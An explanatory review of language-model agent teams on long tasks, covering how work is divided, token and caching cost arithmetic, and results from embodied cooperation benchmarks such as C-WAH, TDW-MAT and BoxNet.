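# Teams of language-model agents on long planning tasks: how they divide work, what communication adds, and what they cost

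## How a team of agents divides a long task, and how its cost is counted

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Most actions are calls to tools, such as a web search, a terminal command or an edit to a file. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also put several agents on one task, each in its own loop, and let them exchange messages. Such teams have steered simulated household robots, written software and searched the web. A team's advantage over one agent and its cost depend on how the task can be divided and how providers charge for text.

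### Why long tasks are hard for one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a rule for updating a history. The history begins with the task. At each step the model reads the history and chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the program adds both to the history. This history makes up most of the agent's context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole context again every time. Providers count text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most tokens it can read at once, about a million for the largest current models.

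A long-horizon task has many dependent steps, and early choices constrain later ones. The simplest reason such tasks fail is that errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It completes t steps with probability qᵗ, which is 37% when q = 0.99 and t = 100. The longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(q) steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to make the hopeful point that raising q from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

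In real models, q is not constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tried this way, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. Planting wrong totals in the history made later answers worse, even in larger models, but not in models trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-5, one of these reasoning models, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

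Those models date from 2025. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* now describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days. The formula also leaves out that agents repair mistakes, for instance when a test fails. So compounding error looks like a weaker reason for splitting up a task than it did a year ago. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does defend that reason, arguing for cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces so that an agent faces one at a time and makes fewer errors on each.

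A second difficulty is that the context fills up. Anthropic estimates in *Pricing* that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000, so eight such papers would fill a million-token window. The quality of a model's work declines well before the window is full. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends. Summarizing the older material makes room, but a summary can drop a detail that a later step needs. Much of the material also goes unused. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that agents later used only 27% of the tokens that their tools returned.

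A plan can also go out of date if the environment does not behave as expected. Chen and colleagues find that as researchers took on less predictable tasks, they moved from planning everything first towards alternating between planning and acting. But in one study they cite, making a full plan and revising it when needed was as accurate on well-defined data tasks as planning step by step, and used a half to a third of the tokens. Either way, an agent needs a current record of what the task requires, what it has done and what it has found out. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) identifies the failure to keep that record as a common cause of trouble. In a team, every agent faces this problem, because each keeps its own version of the record.

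### Three ways to divide the work

A designer can divide the work by role, so that one agent searches and another checks citations, or one writes code and another tests it. Each agent gets short, specialized instructions. But roles tend to depend on one another. A tester has to wait for the programmer to produce something, so a team of specialists may work in turns and save no time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models that learn when to call in helpers and how to split a task would replace roles that designers fix in advance.

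Dividing by independent part means giving several agents the same kind of work on different pieces, such as five companies to research. Epoch AI points out that if one agent researches the companies in sequence, by the fifth it still has everything it read about the first four in its context. With five agents, each would have only the material on its own company. How well this works depends on the task's decomposability, or how far it splits into independent parts. Kim and colleagues describe a clear failure on a planning test set in the game Minecraft. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts. A team with a lead split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed to be assigned.

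Epoch AI believed in 2025 that most economically relevant tasks would split well, but acknowledged that nobody knew the fraction. Park and colleagues have since measured something close to it. They took records of single agents working on benchmark tasks, mostly coding, and had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on. In sessions with under 25,000 tokens of context, an average of 1.3 steps could have run in parallel at any point. In sessions with more than 100,000 tokens, the average was 2.7. Longer sessions therefore include more work that can be done in parallel, but on this evidence far too little to occupy dozens of agents.

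The remaining option is to separate planning from execution. One agent writes the steps and another carries them out, which keeps file listings and error messages out of the planner's context. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to older reinforcement-learning systems in which a manager set goals for workers. This approach fails when the executor cannot carry out the plan, so the executor has to send information back to the planner. Many systems combine all of these options by having a lead agent plan and then hand independent parts to helpers, some of which have special roles.

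### Team structures, messages and direction

Kim and colleagues classify teams by which agents can message each other. In an independent team, agents don't communicate with one another but send their results to an aggregator, which in their experiments joins the results without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, or lead, which splits the task, assigns the parts to subagents (also called workers), reads their reports and may assign them another round of work. Each subagent works in its own context. A decentralized team has no lead, and all the agents message each other over several rounds until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers message each other directly.

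The choice between an orchestrator and direct messaging among peers matters more as teams grow. An orchestrator with ten workers needs ten channels, while ten peers who all message each other need 45, and a hundred need 4,950. Further rounds of messages also multiply the number of model calls.

Kim and colleagues separate communication from coordination. Communication is passing information, as when a worker reports that the login page crashes. Coordination is deciding who does what, as when the orchestrator takes a worker off the search page and sends it to fix the crash. Either can occur without the other. A program can coordinate agents without any messages between them by assigning each agent its own files before the start, and agents can exchange findings without changing who does what. In a decentralized team, the same messages serve both purposes, which makes it hard to tell which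 one a given message helped with.

Comparing a team with a single agent changes both the division of labor and the messages, so to learn whether the messages help, a researcher has to keep the division and remove the messages. Messages should help most under partial observability, when each agent sees only part of the situation and another agent has the information it lacks. But they also lose information, because a team must compress what each member knows into messages short enough to send, whereas a single agent has access to its entire history.

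### Counting tokens

Let an agent start from a prompt of p tokens and add a tokens to its context at every step. At the first step it reads p tokens, at the second p + a, at the third p + 2a. Over k steps it reads

kp + a·k(k−1)/2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, a result that *Agentic Context Management* (2026) also derives for ordinary chat conversations. Doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the reading once the job is long.

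A single agent that takes k = 100 steps, with a starting prompt of p = 5,000 tokens and a = 1,000 tokens added per step, reads 5.45 million tokens in total. Of these, 500,000 come from rereading the prompt and 4.95 million from rereading its own history. At the last step, its context holds 104,000 tokens. These figures are realistic. In two public collections of real coding sessions, Park and colleagues found averages of 84 and 87 steps, and average lengths of 99,000 and 140,000 tokens.

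If four workers split the job and take 25 steps each, each worker reads 425,000 tokens. Together they read 1.7 million, less than a third of the single agent's total. With n workers and no waste, the formula becomes kp + a·k(k/n − 1)/2, so splitting the job doesn't change the first term but divides the larger second term by about n.

Repeated reading and extra steps can erase the team's saving. Suppose each worker must first read 25,000 tokens of shared material, such as the specification and the main source files, and that redone work and messages push each worker to 50 steps. The four workers would then read 9.9 million tokens in total, 82% more than the single agent. The longer start alone, with 25 steps each, would bring the total to 3.7 million, still less than the single agent reads. The extra steps alone, with the short start, would bring it to 5.9 million, slightly more than the single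 agent reads. These totals exclude the orchestrator, which would add 290,000 tokens over 20 steps of the same size.

A starting prompt of 5,000 tokens is fairly low. Park and colleagues counted about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the user types anything, and any worker that starts from the same setup reads them again. The researchers also estimated how much separate contexts would save by replaying their recorded sessions as if each strand of work had carried only the history it depended on. Input tokens fell by 8% in the shortest sessions and 33% in the longest. Both savings are well below the 69% in the simplified example with four workers, even though the replay included no messages or extra steps.

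### From tokens to money

Providers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that, under prompt caching, a provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. An agent's context normally grows only at the end, so at each step nearly all of it is cached, and only the newest addition is charged as new input.

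The discount has become very steep. At the start of December 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $10 per million for input that it also writes to a five-minute cache, and $0.20 per million for reading from that cache. Output cost $40 per million. OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026 put GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input, $12.50 for cache writes, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Applied to the example, counting input only and letting each worker fill its own cache, those prices give:

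| Setup | Tokens read | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, cached | GPT-6 Astra, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 100 steps | 5.45 million | $43.60 | $2.11 | $6.65 |
| Four workers, 25 steps each | 1.7 million | $13.60 | $1.48 | $3.03 |
| Four workers, 50 steps each, 25,000-token start | 9.9 million | $79.20 | $4.88 | $13.30 |

Caching lowers every team's cost, as well as the single agent's, but by different proportions. On Fable 5.2, it cuts the 25-step team's saving over one agent from 69% to 30%, because the rereading that the team avoids costs almost nothing when cached. ItKeeps the 50-step team more expensive than the single agent, raising the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3, because each worker's copy of the shared material is charged at the full price for writing to the cache. If the copies are identical and one worker has already cached the material, the others can read it from there,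 and the team's cost drops to about $4.15. Counting output doesn't narrow any of these gaps. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens in each step, output adds $0.80 for 100 steps, whether one agent or a team takes them, and $1.60 for the wasteful team's 200 steps.

The argument that a team saves money by keeping contexts short is therefore much weaker at current prices, but it still holds in part. Park and colleagues still find that rereading makes up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions. Caches can also fail. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse drops to 1% or lower in applications that keep rearranging their context. Teams are particularly vulnerable because they spend time waiting. If an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens of context waits more than five minutes for its workers, its cache may expire, and writing the context again then costs $1.00,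 where reading it would have cost $0.02. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings from caching of 41% to 80% over 500 research sessions. The table implies a saving of 95% for a single agent on Fable 5.2, but that model has a larger cache discount and the calculation leaves out output.

### From tokens to time

A team's cost is the sum of its agents' costs. Its running time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. For the single agent in the example, that path is 100 steps. For the team whose workers take 50 steps each, it is 50 steps plus whatever the orchestrator needs to split the task and combine the results. That team costs more than twice as much as the single agent but, if steps take equally long, finishes in a little over half the time, so a customer in a hurry might choose it. If each worker had to wait for the previous one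 to finish, the path would be 200 steps long, and the team would be both slower and more expensive than the single agent.

In the dependency measurements of Park and colleagues, 2.7 steps on average can run side by side, so even a perfectly organized team can finish at most about 2.7 times faster. A single agent can also be made faster without dividing the task. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates output up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. In the example, that would raise the single agent's input bill to $4.22, still below the 50-step team's $4.88. Fast mode speeds up only the model's writing, so it does little for a task that consists mostly of waiting for web pages or test runs.

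### Judging a team

Three questions apply to any team. How did it divide the work, and were the parts actually independent? Did the messages help, as shown by a comparison that changed the messages but kept the division the same? How much did the team cost compared with a single-agent baseline, in which one agent is given the same task?

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage by which a team's use exceeds a single agent's. The figure depends heavily on the unit. For the 50-step team, it is 100% in steps, 82% in tokens read, and 131% in dollars at Fable 5.2's cached prices. Records can also be incomplete. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, found that the main log of a coding session undercounted its subagents' tokens tenfold.

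A team that uses more computation than a single agent may score higher only because of the extra computation. An equal-budget comparison controls for this by giving the single agent the same total budget as the team. The result can still depend on how the single agent uses that budget. With 9.9 million tokens to read, the single agent in the example could continue for 136 steps, only 36% more than before, because each further step rereads a longer history. If it instead started afresh after its first attempt, the same budget would cover nearly a whole second attempt.

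## Two household robots for whom talking takes time

In an early test of language-model teams, communicating took time away from the task. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, placed two simulated robots in a house and gave them a shared chore, such as setting the table. Each robot sees at most the room it is in. It can learn about the other rooms by walking there or by asking its partner, but a robot that sends a message does nothing else during that step. Neither robot leads, so the team is decentralized. Other researchers have since run their own systems in the same simulated houses, and their results are direct evidence on whether messages are worth the time they take.

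### The problem and the two benchmarks

The standard mathematical model for such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Zhang and colleagues add messages to this model and write the problem as

(n, S, {Σᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, G, R, γ, h).

Here n is the number of agents and S is the set of possible states of the house. Σᵢ is the set of messages that agent i can send. Agent i's actions are Aᵢ = Aᵢᵂ ∪ Aᵢᶜ, where Aᵢᵂ contains actions in the world, such as walking or grasping, and Aᵢᶜ contains the action of sending a message. Its observations are Oᵢ = Oᵢᵂ × Oᵢᶜ, which combine what its sensors pick up with any messages it receives. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agents' joint action a turns state s into state s′. G is the list of sub-goals, such as two plates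 on the dinner table. R is the team's reward, which includes a penalty for each action. γ discounts later rewards, and h is the number of steps allowed.

Most importantly, sending a message is an action the robots can choose, like walking, and it takes time. In much earlier work, agents could talk without using any time, or one controller received every agent's observations. In this model, a message helps only if it saves the team more time than it takes, and the saving depends on what the partner already knows, which the sender can't see.

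Zhang and colleagues built two benchmarks on this model. Communicative Watch-And-Help, or C-WAH, has ten test episodes, two for each of five chores such as washing dishes or putting away groceries. Each episode has three to five sub-goals and a limit of 250 steps, and the score is the average number of steps the team needs. C-WAH has a version with camera images and an easier one in which a robot entering a room receives a list of every object there except those inside closed containers. The C-WAH figures below come from the easier version.

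ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) has 24 episodes. In each, the robots look for ten objects, such as apples or pens, and carry them to a bed within 3,000 frames of simulated time. A robot can hold two things, and one of them can be a container with room for three objects. The score is the share of objects delivered.

On both benchmarks, a robot can send up to 500 characters at a time. Sending a message takes one step on C-WAH, where a good team finishes in about 50 steps, and one frame on TDW-MAT. In a TDW-MAT log that Zhang and colleagues print, fetching a basket took 295 frames. Communication therefore takes up a much smaller share of the time on TDW-MAT, although the researchers describe it as costly on both benchmarks.

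### How CoELA decides what to say and whether to say it

Zhang and colleagues designed CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent), which has five modules. The perception module turns camera images into a map of objects, containers and agents. The memory module stores that map, the task's progress, the partner's last known position, recent actions and messages, and the code for carrying out actions. The map can be out of date if the partner has moved something while out of sight.

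The communication module gives a language model a text summary of this memory and asks it to write the most useful message it can. The planning module then lists the currently available actions, such as exploring the bedroom or opening a particular cabinet, adds "send this message" to the list, and asks the model to reason step by step and pick one. The execution module uses ordinary path-finding code to turn the choice into movements. Zhang and colleagues tried letting the language model control each movement directly, but the model was slow and had trouble finishing any task.

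The agent drafts a message before choosing an action, so the planning model can compare the message itself with the possible moves, but the agent also spends time on messages it never sends. In one published example, the robot Alice drafts a request for her partner Bob to put down his apple and search the bedroom. The planning model instead has Alice open a kitchen cabinet.

### Results in 2023

On C-WAH, one robot using a search-based planner needed 111 steps on average. Two such robots needed 75, and two CoELA robots using GPT-4 needed 57. On TDW-MAT, one robot using a rule-based planner delivered 43% of the objects, two delivered 61%, and two CoELA robots delivered 71%. Zhang and colleagues averaged the planners' results over five runs but could afford only one run of CoELA.

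Two-thirds of the improvement on C-WAH, 36 of the 54 steps, therefore came from adding a second conventional robot. The other 18 came from the language model, though not necessarily from conversation. When Zhang and colleagues switched off messages between two CoELA robots, performance did not drop significantly. A CoELA robot paired with a conventional planner also did almost as well as two CoELA robots, with 59 steps on C-WAH and 0.69 of the objects on TDW-MAT. Removing the memory module, by contrast, nearly doubled the number of steps.

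The researchers' explanation is that a useful message requires an accurate idea of what the partner is doing, which the models of 2023 often lacked. In one failure, Alice saw Bob holding a container and an object and sent a message telling him to put the object into the container, which he was already doing. GPT-3.5 produced more useless messages than GPT-4 and needed more steps. But a small open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, did well after some training. It delivered 0.53 of the objects on TDW-MAT before Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 572 hand-picked examples of good decisions by GPT-4, and 0.70 afterward.

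### Successors with more organized dialogue

If CoELA's messages were badly chosen, one remedy is to restrict when agents may send them. *REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) allows messages on four occasions. Agents report their positions and surroundings at the start, announce each completed sub-goal, ask about a partner's past actions when a plan may be out of date, and answer such questions. Before asking, an agent estimates from what it last saw and heard whether its partner could have reached the object since. If that looks unlikely, it goes ahead without asking. With the small model GPT-4o mini, REVECA needed 44.2 steps on C-WAH, compared with 65.5 for CoELA on the same model and 57 for CoELA on GPT-4.

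REVECA sends fewer messages because it does more reasoning, which C-WAH doesn't count. In the researchers' timings, estimating what the partner had done took 6.2 seconds of model time, and writing a message took 1.3 seconds. A real robot might sometimes save time by messaging its partner without first working out whether it needs to.

The opposite remedy is for the robots to talk more, about a plan for the whole task. In CoELA each robot plans only its own next action. *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has one robot write a joint plan that assigns sub-tasks to each robot. The other comments on the plan based on its own view of the house, and the first revises it, for up to three rounds. The robots reopen the discussion whenever one of them finds a target object or completes a sub-task.

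Liu and colleagues tested these parts separately on TDW-MAT with GPT-3.5, in the version where the simulator identifies objects for the robots. Without a joint plan, the pair delivered 73% of the objects. They delivered 74% when one agent wrote a plan alone, 77% when they discussed the plan, and 84% when they also revised it during the task. This is evidence for dialogue, on the benchmark where dialogue takes little time. But the largest gain came from revision, which added both fresh planning and more discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the messages. Allowing a fourth or fifth round of discussion brought no improvement.

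TDW-MAT's clock also leaves out most of the time this dialogue takes, because the simulation, unlike a real kitchen, pauses while the models confer. On food tasks, messages took up an average of 56 of the 3,000 frames, less than 2%. But the agents updated their plan 14 times per task at 20.4 seconds each, or nearly five minutes of a 26-minute run (about 18%). On the other tasks, the share was about 25%.

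*CaPo* also tests a single language-model agent on the same chores, a comparison missing from the original C-WAH results. With GPT-4, one agent needed 93 steps, two needed 51, three needed 46 and four needed 45. Multiplying steps by the number of agents gives total work of 93, 102, 138 and 180 agent-steps. The second agent nearly halves the time for about 10% more work. Liu and colleagues remark that setting a dinner table doesn't take four waiters, and in these results the fourth agent saves one step while adding 42 agent-steps.

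Zu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, go further and have the agents discuss several alternative plans. In their system, CoTS, one agent proposes plans, and the other criticizes each one and scores it for how well it divides the work and how much walking it requires. The plans form a tree in which each branch develops an earlier proposal. To choose which plan s to develop next, the program computes

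V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the average score of the plan and its descendants, N(s) is how often the search has visited it, and N(p) is how often it has visited the parent plan. The first term favors plans that have scored well and the second favors plans that the search has neglected, with w setting the balance. A separate check decides whether the current plan still fits the situation, so that the agents don't keep changing course. According to the supplement to *Collaborative Tree Search*, the pair needed 49 steps on C-WAH, and each plan update took 7,923 characters of discussion and 26.8 seconds.

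### Scoring a message against a move

By 2025, a pair of robots might exchange thousands of characters before either picked up an object. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (February 2026), Seo, Lim and colleagues have the agent treat a message as one more option and send it only when it scores higher than acting. They also assume that a message arrives one step late. The paper's first author also led the work on REVECA.

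Their system, PCE, calls a language model three times in succession, as Planner, Composer and Evaluator. The Planner reasons about what to do next. The Composer searches that reasoning for assumptions and arranges them in a tree up to three levels deep, with one action at the end of every path. Suppose the robot needs forks and the Planner has assumed that the bathroom cabinet holds one. If the assumption is true, the best action is to open the cabinet. If it is false, the next question is whether Bob has already taken the fork. If he probably has, the best action is to ask him. Otherwise, it is to search the kitchen.

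The Evaluator then scores each path as

U = L × G − λC.

L is the likelihood that the path's assumptions are true. G is the gain, or how far the action would advance the goal if those assumptions are true. C is the cost of the action, which depends on distance for a move and on length for a message. λ is the weight given to C. The agent takes the action with the highest U.

For example, let λ = 1. Searching a distant room might have a likelihood of 0.6, a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.18. Asking the partner might score 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the agent asks. The gain from asking is lower because the agent would still have to fetch the object after getting an answer. If the room is near and the cost of searching it is only 0.05, searching scores 0.43, so the agent searches instead. The two options score the same when the cost of searching is 0.13.

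All of these numbers are a language model's estimates, given as ratings from 1 to 5. Seo and colleagues compared the ratings with those of four human experts and found average differences of 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. They call this strong alignment, which seems generous on a five-point scale. If one point corresponds to 0.2, raising the likelihood of the distant search by a point lifts its score from 0.18 to 0.34, almost the same as the score for asking.

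### Five systems on the same small model

Seo and colleagues ran PCE and its four predecessors on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. The table gives averages per episode for teams of two.

| System | C-WAH: steps | Messages | Tokens | TDW-MAT: objects delivered | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.76 | 1.70 | 44,354 | 87.5% | 3.58 | 197,807 |
| REVECA | 46.80 | 6.00 | 46,312 | 81.3% | 43.76 | 185,454 |
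| CoELA | 60.40 | 9.88 | 55,467 | 62.5% | 13.33 | 113,059 |
| CaPo | 60.82 | 8.72 | 41,702 | 73.3% | 70.79 | 281,405 |
| CoTS | 64.00 | 10.24 | 44,628 | 75.0% | 108.92 | 411,392 |

On C-WAH, the two systems that send the fewest messages also finish in the fewest steps. PCE sends 1.70 messages, compared with 9.88 for CoELA, and finishes almost 18 steps sooner. Each message takes only one step, so sending about eight fewer directly saves at most about eight steps. The rest of the savings must come from better decisions about where to go.

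PCE and REVECA probably make better decisions partly because they tell the model how far each robot is from each object. A robot can then leave the kitchen to a partner that is closer to it, without a discussion. CoELA's published prompt for C-WAH leaves distances out, and Zhang and colleagues listed the neglect of spatial information among CoELA's weaknesses. When the REVECA researchers removed the distance comparison from their own system, it needed 71.6 steps instead of 44.2, by far the largest effect of any part they removed.

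PCE's Planner on its own, with distances but no tree or scoring, took 46.69 steps, sent 2.39 messages and used 26,679 tokens. Since the Planner alone already sends few messages, the scoring rule doesn't explain why PCE sends so few. The rule also doesn't penalize messages heavily, because the Evaluator's instructions give any message the lowest cost rating, the same as a walk of less than three meters. Adding the tree and the scoring saves about four steps but uses 66% more tokens. Seo and colleagues report the same 46.69 steps for another variant, so one of the two figures may be a misprint, but a version without the Composer took nearly the same number, 46.82.

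On TDW-MAT the number of messages is a poor guide to success. REVECA sends more than three times as many messages as CoELA and delivers far more objects, which makes sense because a message takes only one frame out of 3,000. PCE again delivers the most objects, 40% more than CoELA, but it uses 75% more tokens (about 198,000 versus 113,000). PCE makes three model calls per decision. On C-WAH it offsets the extra tokens by finishing early, but on TDW-MAT there is usually still something to fetch when time runs out, so the extra tokens add up.

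Larger teams also did better with PCE than with CaPo. Three PCE agents finished C-WAH in 34.60 steps and four in 28.50, so the fourth agent still saved time. Four agents finished in two-thirds of the time two agents took, while doing a third more work in total. CaPo's figures came from a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but adding agents plausibly helps more when they don't have to agree on a plan.

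### Newer models

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Seo and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other small models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. PCE came first on both benchmarks with both models. With gpt-oss-20b on TDW-MAT, it sent slightly more messages than CoELA (13.75 versus 11.62) and still delivered 81% of the objects, compared with 55% for CoELA. This is further evidence that PCE's advantage doesn't come only from sending fewer messages.

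*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) extends the tests on both benchmarks to Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and the full-size GPT-4o. *LLawCo* (2026) trains its agents to cooperate and tests them on TDW-MAT, but leaves out C-WAH, which has no training episodes. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o are still well behind Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and their results may not carry over to stronger models. A stronger model should be better at guessing what its partner is doing, which makes messages less necessary, but it should also write more useful messages. Tests on these benchmarks haven't yet shown which effect is larger.

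### What the messages themselves contribute

Seo and colleagues also changed only the messages in PCE and ran it again on C-WAH. The pair needed 45.38 steps with no messages and 42.76 when it sent a message only if the message scored highest. When it tried to settle every uncertainty by asking before it moved, it needed 46.69 steps and 4.78 messages. Compared with no messages, selective messages saved 2.6 steps, or about 6%, and asking first added 1.3 steps.

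Something similar happened in tests of REVECA when each agent had to broadcast what it saw before every action. The robots walked a little less, 37.3 meters instead of 38.4, because they never acted on stale information. But they took 45.5 steps instead of 44.2, because the broadcasts used more time than the shorter walks saved. When the house contained 20 additional irrelevant objects, constant broadcasting took fewer steps than REVECA's selective messages, 52.1 compared with 53.4.

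These differences are small for a benchmark of ten episodes, and PCE's sensitivity tests give some idea of the noise. The system normally keeps the last three messages in memory. When Seo and colleagues changed that to two, the average rose from 42.76 steps to 49.5, and with four it rose to 49.7. Remembering four messages instead of three should barely affect agents that send fewer than two per episode. If chance can move the average by seven steps, a saving of 2.6 steps is weak evidence. The safest reading is that a few well-chosen messages help two AI agents slightly on these chores, and that frequent messages often take as many steps as they save.

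### When the partner is a person

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people to control Alice, one of the two robots, on the ten C-WAH tasks, for 80 trials in total. The participants worked alone, with a conventional planner that sent template messages, with CoELA, or with a CoELA that could not communicate. Turning off messages had made no significant difference when both agents were AI, but with a human partner the silent version was less efficient. The participants also trusted it less, rating it 4.7 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the version that talked (p = 0.0003).

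Constant talk also does more harm when the partner is a person. Seo and colleagues had twelve people work with three versions of PCE on C-WAH. The teams needed an average of 72.42 steps with the normal version, 75.67 with a silent one and 114.25 with one that had to send a message before every physical action. Forced messages therefore added more than 40 steps with a person, compared with about one step for REVECA's forced broadcasts between AI agents. "The agent talked too much, and my workflow was constantly interrupted," one participant said. Participants rated the normal version significantly higher than the silent one for trust and for acting in line with their intentions. They also rated it significantly higher than the talkative one for usefulness and efficiency.

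The content of the messages seems to matter as much as their number. In the REVECA study, which also had twelve participants, people complained that CoELA sent status reports and plans when they had asked it a question. They also found it disruptive when an agent always asked before acting, because its questions often had little to do with what they were doing. Yet people did well with CaPo and CoTS, which discuss plans at length. Three participants needed 44 steps with CaPo and 47 with CoELA, and in a separate test eight participants needed 43 with CoTS and 48 with CoELA. Participants also gave CaPo and CoTS higher marks for trust than CoELA. The groups were small, but the results suggest that people will tolerate a lot of conversation if it helps them decide who does what.

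## Robot teams directed by one planner or by conversation

CoELA and its successors give each robot its own language model and let the robots talk as equals. Alternatively, one model can choose every robot's actions. The robots then don't need to talk, but the model needs information about the whole situation and must consider every robot's options at once. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared the two approaches with up to 32 simulated robots.

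### Four designs for moving boxes

In the conversational design, which Chen and colleagues call DMAS, every robot has its own agent and the agents speak in turn. Each reads what the others have said in that round and adds a comment, until one of them ends the discussion by listing an action for every robot. In the central design, CMAS, a single model assigns all the actions.

The other two designs are hybrids. In HMAS-1, a central model writes a first plan and the robots' agents take turns discussing it. In HMAS-2, the central model writes a plan, each robot's agent checks only its own assignment, and the central model revises the plan until no agent objects. The central design has only one agent, however many robots it controls, so it serves as the single-agent baseline for the other three.

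The simplest task, BoxNet1, takes place on a grid of cells with one fixed arm in each. An arm can pass a box to a neighboring cell, put a box on a target in its own cell, or do nothing. Suppose there are four arms and an orange box in arm 1's cell belongs on a target in arm 2's cell. The central planner reads a list of every cell's contents and every arm's possible actions. It replies with one action per arm, starting with arm 1 passing the orange box to arm 2. An ordinary program checks that each action is on the list, and then the arms move. The round takes one model call, or two if the program finds an error.

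In the conversational design, arm 1's agent proposes passing the box. Arm 2's agent agrees and adds a move of its own, and the agents for arms 3 and 4 do the same. The round takes four calls if the fourth agent then closes the discussion, and eight if all four speak again. HMAS-2 needs five calls if all four arms accept their assignments, one for the plan and four for the checks, and ten if an objection forces a second plan.

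The total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of calls, because each speaker rereads all the earlier comments. If the description of the situation takes 2,000 tokens and each comment takes 100, a central planner reads 2,000 tokens, while four talking agents read 8,600 if each speaks once and 18,800 if each speaks twice. With 32 arms, even if the description stayed the same length, the description and comments together would exceed the 8,192-token window of the GPT-4 model in the study before every arm had spoken twice.

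### Results as the teams grew

Chen and colleagues tested teams of 4, 8, 16 and 32 robot arms on BoxNet1 and on BoxNet2, a harder version in which boxes can collide. They also tested teams of 4 to 10 robots carrying boxes through a warehouse and lifting boxes together, with ten trials for each team size. The conversational design used the most calls and tokens but had the lowest success rate. It succeeded in 25% of BoxNet1 trials, compared with 82.5% for HMAS-2, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). The agents often repeated one another or kept proposing the same move.

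The central planner used the fewest calls and tokens. Its success rate was close to HMAS-2's with few robots but fell much faster as the teams grew. In the warehouse, where two robots in the same spot count as a collision and end the trial, the central planner did worse than HMAS-2 at every team size. One reason is that the planner has to find a good joint plan in a single answer, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of robots. If each arm has five options, four arms have 625 joint plans and 32 arms have more than 10²².

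HMAS-2 did best on all four tasks because the robots' agents caught mistakes in the plan, such as two boxes heading for the same corner. Catching these mistakes may not require a separate agent for each robot. Chen and colleagues didn't test a central planner that used the same number of calls to check its own plan, so the benefit may come simply from checking the plan again.

How many extra tokens that second look uses depends on how many mistakes there are to catch. In a 3D simulation, both the central planner and HMAS-2 succeeded every time. With three robot arms, HMAS-2 used more than three times as many tokens as the central planner and saved no steps. With six arms, HMAS-2 used only about 11% more tokens, and the central planner needed about 35% more steps.

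These results are weaker evidence about conversation between robots that know different things, because Chen and colleagues gave every agent a full description of the scene. No agent could tell the others about a box they hadn't seen, so messages could help only with deciding who did what. HMAS-2 did much better with a record of past states and actions than with no record, but adding the earlier dialogue to that record made its performance slightly worse.

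### Where the time goes

In *Generative AI in Embodied Systems*, Wan, Qian and colleagues (2025) timed 14 systems, including CoELA and versions of Chen and colleagues' designs. Five were single agents. A step took 10 to 30 seconds on average, and a whole task took 10 to 40 minutes. Language-model modules accounted for 70.2% of the time, but in RoCo, a system for robot arms, movement took 49.4% of the time.

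CoELA made three model calls per step. Writing messages took 16.1% of its running time, planning took 36.5% and selecting actions took 10.3%. It sent only 20% of the messages it drafted. If unsent drafts take as long to write as sent ones, CoELA spent about 13% of its running time on messages it never sent. Wan and colleagues recommend deciding whether a message is needed before writing it.

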